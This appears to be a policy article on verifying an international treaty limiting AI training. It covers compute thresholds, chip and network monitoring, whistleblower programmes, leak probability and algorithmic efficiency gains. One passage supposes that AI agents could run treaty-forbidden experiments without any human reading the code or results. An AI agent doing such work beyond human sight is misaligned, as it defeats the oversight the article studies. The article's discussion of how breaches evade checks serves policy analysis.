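# AI treaty violations that no human insider would witness

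## What an AI treaty would limit, and how compliance would be checked

An AI treaty, as used here, is an agreement between states to limit how far they develop artificial intelligence. Researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain. As in earlier arms control, a state is unlikely to hold back unless it can check that its rivals are holding back too. Part of the checking would fall to people inside AI projects, who could report breaches they had seen, but they might see little of some breaches. A company might use better methods to get better models while keeping its computing within the limits, or present one large training effort as several small ones. A handful of executives might file a false declaration and tell nobody else. AI agents might do the forbidden work with few people involved.

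No treaty limiting AI training is in force. The United States and China ended a summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did set up a dialogue on testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but made no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

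### Training, FLOP and chips

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large collections of numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training is the automated process that sets the weights. It runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of data. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model general patterns of language and knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, and it does not change the weights.

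The size of a training run is usually measured by how much arithmetic it took, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total arithmetic, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Developers train large models on AI chips, which are processors that perform many of these operations at once. One widely used chip, the Nvidia H100, performs 989 trillion of them per second in a standard 16-bit number format. An H100-equivalent is that much computing speed, whichever chips supply it. Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of such chips running for months.

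Governments worry about what a model can do, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer a treaty that limits capabilities directly. But they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing it afterwards comes late, because once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control who runs it and for what, as well as who trains the next one. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training.

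One advantage of limiting computing is that a developer can estimate it beforehand, from the design of the model and the amount of data. Computing also leaves physical traces, since it requires expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that only one firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that production depends on. A numerical limit is also harder to dispute than a verbal description. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons for much the same reason, so the two sides did not have to argue over what counted as a large bomb.

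Still, computing is a stand-in for capability, which is what matters. As methods and data improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so even a perfect count of FLOP can fail to track capability.

### The draft agreement and its thresholds

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, could end in human extinction. They want a halt that might last decades, though they concede in the draft that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Experts disagree widely about the danger. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share its premise, because it is a complete treaty text with figures specific enough to let them ask precisely what a given breach would look like.

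| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Training above 10²² FLOP and below the prohibited levels | Report beforehand, written approval, monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared facilities only, under monitoring |

The top limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Many of those models have public weights, which nobody can recall. The separate limit on post-training addresses this by counting any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so people could keep using old models but could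 not train them further on a large scale.

A developer would need permission for a training run above the reporting threshold but below the ban. Before the run started, the state concerned would send the treaty's technical body a declaration with all the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and from China would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking, among other things, that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would sit above the technical body and act by consensus.

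The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, working in an 8-bit format at half their theoretical maximum, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, a small undeclared cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect nearly no private individuals. To stop owners from combining small clusters, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share sufficiently fast connections, or work jointly on a task. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and would then update its register at least every 90 days.

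Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide from outsiders because of its size and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The draft's threshold of 16 is therefore well below the size that satellites and power records can reliably reveal. To find small clusters, a state would have to rely on sales records, police powers and people willing to talk.

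The figures are guesses, as the draft acknowledges, and are based on the methods of mid-2025. The draft says the agreement would suffice if governments adopted it then, but warns that further progress could weaken it. The head of the technical body could therefore change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require the council's agreement.

### Limits on research

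The draft also restricts research, because AI can become more capable without using more computing power. Restricted research includes training methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose models or cut the computing they need, and ways of spreading training over many sites that would let it escape monitoring. The same article covers work on making AI chips faster, more efficient or easier to manufacture. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research is prohibited and which is only controlled, and it could review the controlled research.

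The restrictions on research are the most contentious part of the draft, which acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They are also the hardest part to verify, because ideas don't use electricity that inspectors could measure. The small number of people involved helps somewhat. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps only hundreds critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview those people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But the draft also acknowledges that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which would leave very little to monitor.

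Other work on verification is limited to computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules on the models, data and code involved in large-scale computing, defined as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. They deliberately exclude small-scale activity because monitoring it would intrude on modest clusters and even consumer machines, and would require far more precise instruments. The narrower scope makes their scheme more acceptable, but also means that it does not cover research on a few dozen chips.

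### The means of checking

Verification begins with a declaration, a formal report in which one side, the declaring party, lists its chips and what it has done with them. Baker and colleagues divide what the other side, the verifying party, must then establish into four parts: that the declared models and outputs were produced as described; that those models, data and code obey the rules; that the known data centres did nothing beyond the declared work; and that no hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips exist. A state that wanted to cheat would target the check it had the best chance of evading, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check, although small violations spread over several checks could also add up.

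The same paper lists six layers of verification to meet these four requirements. Security features inside the chips could keep traces of each chip's activity for confidential analysis. Network taps, devices on the connections between chips, could intercept the data passing through for comparison with the declared work. Sensors outside the chips could measure quantities such as power use, which would allow compute accounting, the comparison of what the chips could have computed with what their owner declared. Whistleblower programmes would encourage and protect staff who report violations. Interviews might reveal inconsistencies in what staff say. National intelligence agencies would continue to use human sources, intercepted signals and intrusion into computer networks. The draft treaty uses most of the same methods and adds challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site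 at short notice.

In theory, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, but the layers are far from equally ready. Security features in chips are very hard to trust because the other side may have supplied the chips, and states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. The strongest network taps need redesigned hardware around the chips. States would have to manufacture and install the sensors, and analyzing their readings probably requires a separate set of computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three layers until research advances considerably.

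Whistleblower programmes have none of these problems, which largely explains their prominence. The paper rates them "relatively simple, precedented, and implementation-ready". A secure reporting channel and a promise of asylum also cost far less than fitting every large data centre with new equipment. And a person can notice things that no instrument on a chip would detect, such as a second data centre. Scher and colleagues stress their value for detecting work inside military facilities, where rival states may be unable to gather any intelligence. They suggest that people in a secret project may be frightened of what they are building, and that the possibility of a report would deter some violations.

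Parts of the scheme have precedents. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of it. A 1949 American law allowed the United States to admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. International nuclear safeguards, the closest model for an AI treaty, do not explicitly protect informants from their own governments. The draft would fill that gap by requiring its members to forbid retaliation and to offer asylum to informants and their families. It covers reports of concealed chips, prohibited training or research, and false declarations. States have shown that they can make such arrangements, but no treaty has included them on a comparable scale, so it is unclear how many violations they would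 bring to light.

Baker and colleagues are also cautious, calling the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Keeping hundreds of staff silent about a secret project is much harder than keeping five loyal people silent. For advanced models running on a small scale, they judge all the layers that rely on personnel unlikely to be robust, because the work needs so few people.

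## What has to be true for an insider to report a breach

Whistleblower protection helps a treaty only if someone inside the project has something to report. Six conditions must all hold for a report to reach the verifying party and lead to anything. Some act must depart from permitted work. Someone who had no part in the decision must see it, and that person must know both the rule and what the company or state declared. The person must also be willing to speak, have a safe way to do so, and convince whoever receives the report.

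Here, an insider witness is a person inside the project who sees a breach, can recognise it as one, and took no part in deciding on it. Proposals for whistleblower programmes mostly deal with protecting such people, paying them and keeping them anonymous, but the breaches discussed here usually have no such witness.

### Seeing a breach and recognising it

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different kinds of violation, and the number varies widely. A hidden data centre would involve builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and law, as well as the researchers who used it. Because it requires no construction work, a false declaration about a known training run would involve far fewer people: the researchers who worked on the run, the officials who ordered or coordinated the deception, and any engineers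 who had to fool the monitoring equipment.

A project's headcount can overstate how many people could report a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the public credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But an engineer who sees a training job run on 4,000 chips can't tell whether it complies with the treaty without also knowing the treaty's limit and how much computing the company declared to inspectors. If one in a hundred contributors to a project the size of Llama 3 knew both the true and declared amounts of computing, there would be about five possible witnesses.

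As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the declarations. The company would load them onto a computer in a jointly secured room, and an employee would read the ones related to their own work. Representatives of both sides would be present but unable to see the screen. The verifying party could then ask the employee whether anything looked wrong, without learning trade secrets. People who had seen part of a breach without realising it could then become witnesses. However, this would catch only the mismatches that one employee's knowledge can expose. Baker and colleagues also concede that a determined company might compartmentalise its work well enough, and choose loyal enough people, for every accomplice to lie.

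A witness also needs a rule that is clear enough to apply, but under the draft treaty the technical body could later move the boundary of restricted research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests teaching researchers at high-risk organisations the rules, the penalties and the ways to report, which would cost little. Scher also considers regular attestations, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned, but expects these to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Honest employees who have seen no restricted research can sign in good faith even if it is taking place.

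*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders. One exception was Harry Markopolos, who reported the Madoff fraud from outside. At least 90 percent also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how many employees with partial knowledge kept quiet or reported it without effect. Still, it suggests that a vague suspicion is seldom enough, and some breaches of an AI treaty would give no one more than a vague suspicion.

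### Where the four breaches lose their witness

When a company gets better models from the same declared computing power, there may be no single forbidden act for an insider to see. Staff clean datasets, fix inefficient code and adjust training settings, much as they would on permitted work, and the gain may come from hundreds of these changes combined. A treaty can forbid research that greatly raises capability, but an employee would still have to identify when ordinary improvement became a breach.

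If a developer divides a large training effort among small declared runs, each team sees a real run that is accurately declared and below the threshold. The breach exists only in the total, so a witness would have to know that the runs all contributed to one model and add them up.

If a few executives file a false declaration, they know everything needed to recognize the breach, including the rule and the declared figure. But they all took part in the decision, so they are accomplices. One of them may have a change of heart and confess, but a verifying party would be unwise to rely on that.

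As AI agents do more of the work and fewer people are on each project, forbidden experiments could run without anyone reading the code or the results. Better protection for whistleblowers wouldn't help in these cases, because no one would have witnessed the breach.

### Willingness, a safe channel and a hearing

If there is a witness, the next obstacle is fear. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and at least 13 percent received death threats. (The ranges reflect cases with missing information.) Before speaking out, at least 43 percent worried about retaliation and at least 47 percent about the social consequences. At least 87 percent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. That is encouraging for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but again, the sample includes only people who overcame their fear.

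Employees also judge the risk by what happens to colleagues who deal with outsiders. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the decision concerned safety or speaking out, while the researchers accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident.

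The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would void any non-disclosure agreement that blocked a protected report, and would make mistreating a whistleblower a separate violation. Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This model would need adapting, because a state that breaks a treaty does not normally pay a fine that a whistleblower could share.

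Half of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases first reported inside their own organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually reported to an outside body. Reporting internally first is reasonable in a hospital or a bank, but in a project that is deliberately breaking a treaty, it could warn the people responsible.

The employee needs a direct route to the verifying party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as feasible in less than a year, but the programme it describes includes channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Encryption and anonymous browsing do not protect someone who has a camera over their desk or whose computer the state has already compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore favour visits in person to a building that the verifying party controls. The company would have to send all its relevant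 employees there periodically, for visits of equal length, so that a visit would not reveal who had reported something. They doubt that this could cover everyone at a supplier with around 100,000 employees, and would mostly limit it to the staff most likely to know about a breach.

Finally, somebody has to believe the report and act on it. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample had doubted that anyone would. They had some reason to doubt it. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Awards can come years after a tip, so the two numbers don't give a success rate, but they show how much material an office has to sort through. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC handles the tips with a team of only 30 to 50 people.

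False reports are a further problem, especially between rival states. Baker and colleagues suggest paying informants only when investigators can confirm an allegation independently. This is sensible, but it favours reports of breaches that leave evidence to check. Inspectors can search a building that an informant names, but if the informant says only that a model seems better than it ought to be, they still have most of the investigating to do.

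### The chance of at least one report

A simple formula shows why the number of witnesses matters so much. Suppose that *n* people know of a breach and can recognise it, and that each has a chance *p* of reporting it during the period of interest. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

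1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person's chance of reporting, *p*, is an illustrative 1 percent, the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent when 200 people know, about 5 percent when five know, and zero when nobody knows. To match the 200, each of the five would need about a one-in-three chance of reporting. Here *n* counts only people who meet the conditions for a witness, so it can be far smaller than the number of employees.

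The formula assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues in a real organisation read the same news about dismissals, work under the same managers and share a view of whether the project is justified. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the whole workforce is too frightened or too committed to speak. In the other, each member has a 2 percent chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1 percent, but for 200 people the chance of at least one report falls from 87 percent to 49 percent, and adding staff can't raise it above 50 percent. For five people the chance hardly changes, so shared fear or loyalty matters most in large workforces, where the formula gives the highest chance of a report.

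The formula also assumes that everyone has the same *p*, but a leader who wants to break a treaty will not pick employees at random. Baker and colleagues expect a careful violator to rely on a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. If selection cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of five people reports is about 0.5 percent.

Accomplices do sometimes talk, though, so it would be wrong to set *p* at zero for them. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had been complicit in the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. But we can't tell from this sample how often accomplices talk, because it includes only people who spoke successfully.

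Members of a small group are also easier to identify. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that a confidential channel can work perfectly and still fail to protect the person who used it. The organisation still sees the audit that follows the report. If only a few employees had the relevant information, the organisation can guess who talked. Someone in a group of five can foresee this and may decide to say nothing.

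One proposal is to make the choice of audits partly random, so that the organisation can't be sure a report prompted the visit. The proposal measures this protection with a number δ, which limits how much any single report can alter the probabilities of different audit decisions. It includes a proof that an organisation watching every audit can improve its chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2, which is five percentage points when δ is 0.1.

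The protection makes it harder for the auditor to act on reports. The obvious method is to pick a target at random some of the time and otherwise audit the organisation with the most reports against it. Richter and Kusner prove that, under their guarantee, this method can raise the chance of auditing the most-reported organisation by no more than δ over purely random selection. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, the auditor would pick the most-reported one at most 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it chose at random. Their better method adds random noise to a running count of reports, and it becomes accurate once one organisation has far enough more reports than the rest.

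A system that hides individual informants suits a large scandal with many informants, but it does much less for a secret among five people, which may produce only one report. By the definition of δ, one report can raise the chance of an audit by at most δ, whichever method the auditor uses. The more thoroughly the system hides a lone informant, the less it can respond to the report. A verifying party could get around this by inspecting so often that no visit looked unusual, but it would then rely more on the inspections than on the informant.

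### What is known about leaks from large secrets

Nobody has measured *p* for violations of an AI treaty, because there have been none. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate something similar. Grimes wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked Moon landing would need too many people to stay secret. The model starts from the same expression as above, where *N* is the number of people involved and *p* is now each person's chance of leaking in a given year. The yearly leak rate is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is 1 − e^(−φt).

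To estimate *p*, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out. Solving the equation for *p* then gives its minimum value.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Minimum *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
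| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensic scandal | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

At the lowest of these rates, a secret that needs constant upkeep could involve at most 1,257 people if its risk of exposure within ten years was to stay below 5 percent. Smaller groups are more relevant to a treaty. Putting 200 people into the same model gives a ten-year exposure risk of about 0.8 percent at the lowest rate and 38 percent at the highest. For five people, the risk is 0.02 to 1.2 percent. Grimes similarly suggests that real conspiracies probably stay secret because few people know about them, not because each person is exceptionally discreet.

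These numbers deserve little weight individually. Grimes deliberately overstated how many people knew, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The PRISM figure is the agency's entire staff. In the FBI case, only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the affair, although the problems went wider. Using 28 instead of 500 would raise the estimate of *p* about eighteenfold. Grimes also acknowledges a bias in the other direction, because all three secrets came out and secrets that never come out can't enter the calculation. Grimes thinks the overstated headcounts more than make up for this. That may be true of large scandals, but it is hard to know for a secret that five people kept successfully.

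Critics found a plainer mistake within days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, noted that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into an equation that holds only for a constant one. Some of the curves therefore showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which cannot happen. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation and said that the conclusions stood because they rested on the case where the number of conspirators stays constant. The critics accepted that those results survived the error, but Martin Robbins, writing on the same page, objected that nobody could extract a general value of *p* from three cases when one was over fifty times larger than the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest. An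 article in Little Atoms described what remained as a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions added.

Robbins's objection is the most serious one for a treaty. The mathematics of the constant case is sound, and it supports the claim that secrets shared by fewer people last longer if the people keeping them are equally discreet. But a government can't use it to estimate how likely a particular group is to talk. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected equation but still treats leaks as independent events, so it doesn't account for shared loyalty.

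Grimes also counts any leak that exposes the secret, whether deliberate or accidental. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, illustrates why a verifying party needs something more specific. Its official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. On its face, so much leaking under wartime security is good news for anyone hoping to detect a secret AI project.

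But most of them seem to have talked by accident, to people who had no use for the information. The project's investigators followed up the cases, took corrective action in more than 1,200, and usually let the employee off with a reprimand and a warning. In 1943 they looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had been preaching about the enormous energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, though their congregations didn't learn from the sermons that a bomb project existed. The investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago, which they judged harmless.

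A report to a verifying party has to contain enough detail to check, and it has to come from someone who knows what the information means or reach someone who can work it out. Loose talk rarely meets any of these conditions, though foreign intelligence services might assemble a picture from scraps. The history records about 100 cases of suspected espionage, in which the information may have been going to a government that wanted it, and these are a closer parallel to a treaty report than the 1,500 leaks. But employees who believed in the work were unlikely to help a foreign government on purpose, and the official history attributes the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. A state that broke an AI treaty in the name of national survival could appeal to the same feelings.

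## Better models from the same declared computing

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the draft treaty's limit, and inspectors confirm the figure. A year later the developer truthfully declares a second run of the same size. Both runs are within the limit, but the second model is far better because the developer has learned to get more out of each operation.

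### How the same FLOP can produce a better model

A developer can get a better model from the same declared computing by changing the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns a model's input into its output. Before 2017, language models commonly used an architecture called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, processes the pieces of a passage together and needs less arithmetic to perform equally well.

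Developers can also change the training procedure, including the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each error. In Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, a model spent the first 20 to 40 percent of training on groups of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) instead of single ones. It reached the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, two to three times faster than with ordinary training. The FLOP per step, data, optimiser and finished architecture were all unchanged.

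Better data may matter more than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing and the newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders were scraping far more of the web and training separate models to predict which pages would be useful. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help large models less, and that the newer recipes may be valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible.

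After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning uses FLOP, and the draft treaty bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, but developers below that limit could still find ways to gain more from the same amount.

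Finally, a developer can use more computing when running the model, and none of this counts towards a limit on training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes an experiment in which researchers ran models on the same problems tens, hundreds or thousands of times and kept the best answer. The success rate kept rising, though each further gain required multiplying the number of attempts. The method suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming tasks with automatic tests. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

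### Effective compute

Effective compute puts the size of a run and the quality of the methods into one number:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is the training FLOP and *A* is training efficiency relative to a chosen starting date, when *A* equals 1. If a later method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, *A* is 3. Inspectors who count operations perfectly can determine *C* from that count, but not *A*.

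If a treaty fixes *C* at 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency triples each year, then after two years *A* is 9, and a run at the limit matches a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run using the original methods. That is three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. In general, if efficiency multiplies by *r* each year, a total gain of *G* takes ln *G* / ln *r* years. A hundredfold gain takes 4.2 years at 3× a year and 1.1 years at 60×.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times more effective compute moves a model up by about one standard deviation of human performance on exams, which is approximately the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The estimate has wide error bars, but if it is even roughly right, two years at the slower rate would bring nearly one such step with no increase in the computing used.

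### Why estimates of the rate differ so much

The range of 3× to 60× a year comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The two figures measure different things. The lower one is based on language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training.

The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, where Barnett and Scher both work. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each score level on an index of benchmarks, it selects the models that reached that level with less training computing than any before them, and fits a line through them over time. The slope shows how fast the required FLOP fell, which is roughly 16× to 60× a year depending on how one combines the levels.

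*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* tracks how little computing developers need to repeat what an earlier model has already done, which may be easier than doing it first. A commenter accepted that the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought this overstated progress in the underlying methods. The catch-up rate is still often the relevant one for a treaty. If dangerous models already exist when the limit takes effect, the worry is how soon someone can reproduce them while staying under the limit.

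The estimates also depend on the size of the training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes accounted for less than a twofold gain in efficiency, and all of them together for less than a tenfold gain.

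They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extending the trend to the largest runs of 2023, they could explain an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose value depends on size: the switch to transformers, and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, but it suggests that much of the progress that looked like steady invention came from a few inventions that helped more as runs grew.

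A treaty would stop training runs from growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this could reduce measured efficiency gains. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so efficiency appears to have improved by a factor of about 3.3. If the company had kept to 10²⁵ FLOP in the second year, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, an improvement by a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that the difference is small when companies measure progress over months. It could be very large over the decade that the older estimates cover.

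Patel and Han come closest to testing a fixed limit, because they held the budget at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two gains they found multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9× a year. The figure for a leading company is probably higher, because their budget was a hundred thousand times smaller than the draft's limit and they used only public methods and no post-training.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Basis | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after two years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
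|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, fixed small budget | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 years |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

All of these rates come from years when thousands of people were free to look for improvements, so effective research restrictions would lower them. But Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last decades, and even the slowest rate in the table would produce a more than 500-fold gain in ten years.

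### How much computing the research needs

If finding better methods required enormous experiments, the limit on computing would slow the research too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing past innovations required. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the computing used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

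About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to the training of the 2019 model GPT-2, which Scher puts at around 10²¹ FLOP. Both caps are below the draft treaty's reporting thresholds of sixteen H100-equivalents and 10²² FLOP. At the speed the draft assumes, sixteen H100s would perform 10²¹ operations in about 17 hours. The paper that introduced the transformer used some 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which sixteen H100s could perform in about 42 minutes.

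Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP to test. Many of these innovations are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so a researcher can confirm that they work without training a whole model, though testing some of them requires many chips for a short time.

The catalogue could understate or overstate the compute that innovations need. It counts the experiments in published papers and leaves out failed attempts, earlier work, later tests at scale, and unpublished discoveries at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the researchers had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably have managed with less. The FLOP behind each innovation grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation that needs real training would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap might then slow progress.

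The results of Gundlach and colleagues are more encouraging for a verifying party. If the most valuable methods show their full benefit only in large runs, somebody has to carry out a large run to prove it, and large runs are visible. Scher adds that people in the industry report many ideas that do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. For example, the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing computing between model size and data was wrong partly because their experiments were too small, and it took larger ones to correct it.

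The two findings are compatible, and the transformer illustrates both. It took little computing to discover, it already beat the LSTM in small experiments, and its advantage grew with size. Gundlach and colleagues detected that growth using models that would fit on a laptop, so a patient researcher with a few chips could learn a lot about which ideas are worth testing at a larger scale. Under the draft, the larger test would have to take place in a monitored run, so a discovery could stay hidden for much longer than its large-scale use.

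Some people conclude that a treaty should limit the computing available for experiments as well as for final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, cutting research computing to a tenth while keeping the same staff would slow progress to about 35 percent of its current rate. This would be a considerable slowdown, but a hundredfold gain that now takes 4.2 years would still arrive in 12.

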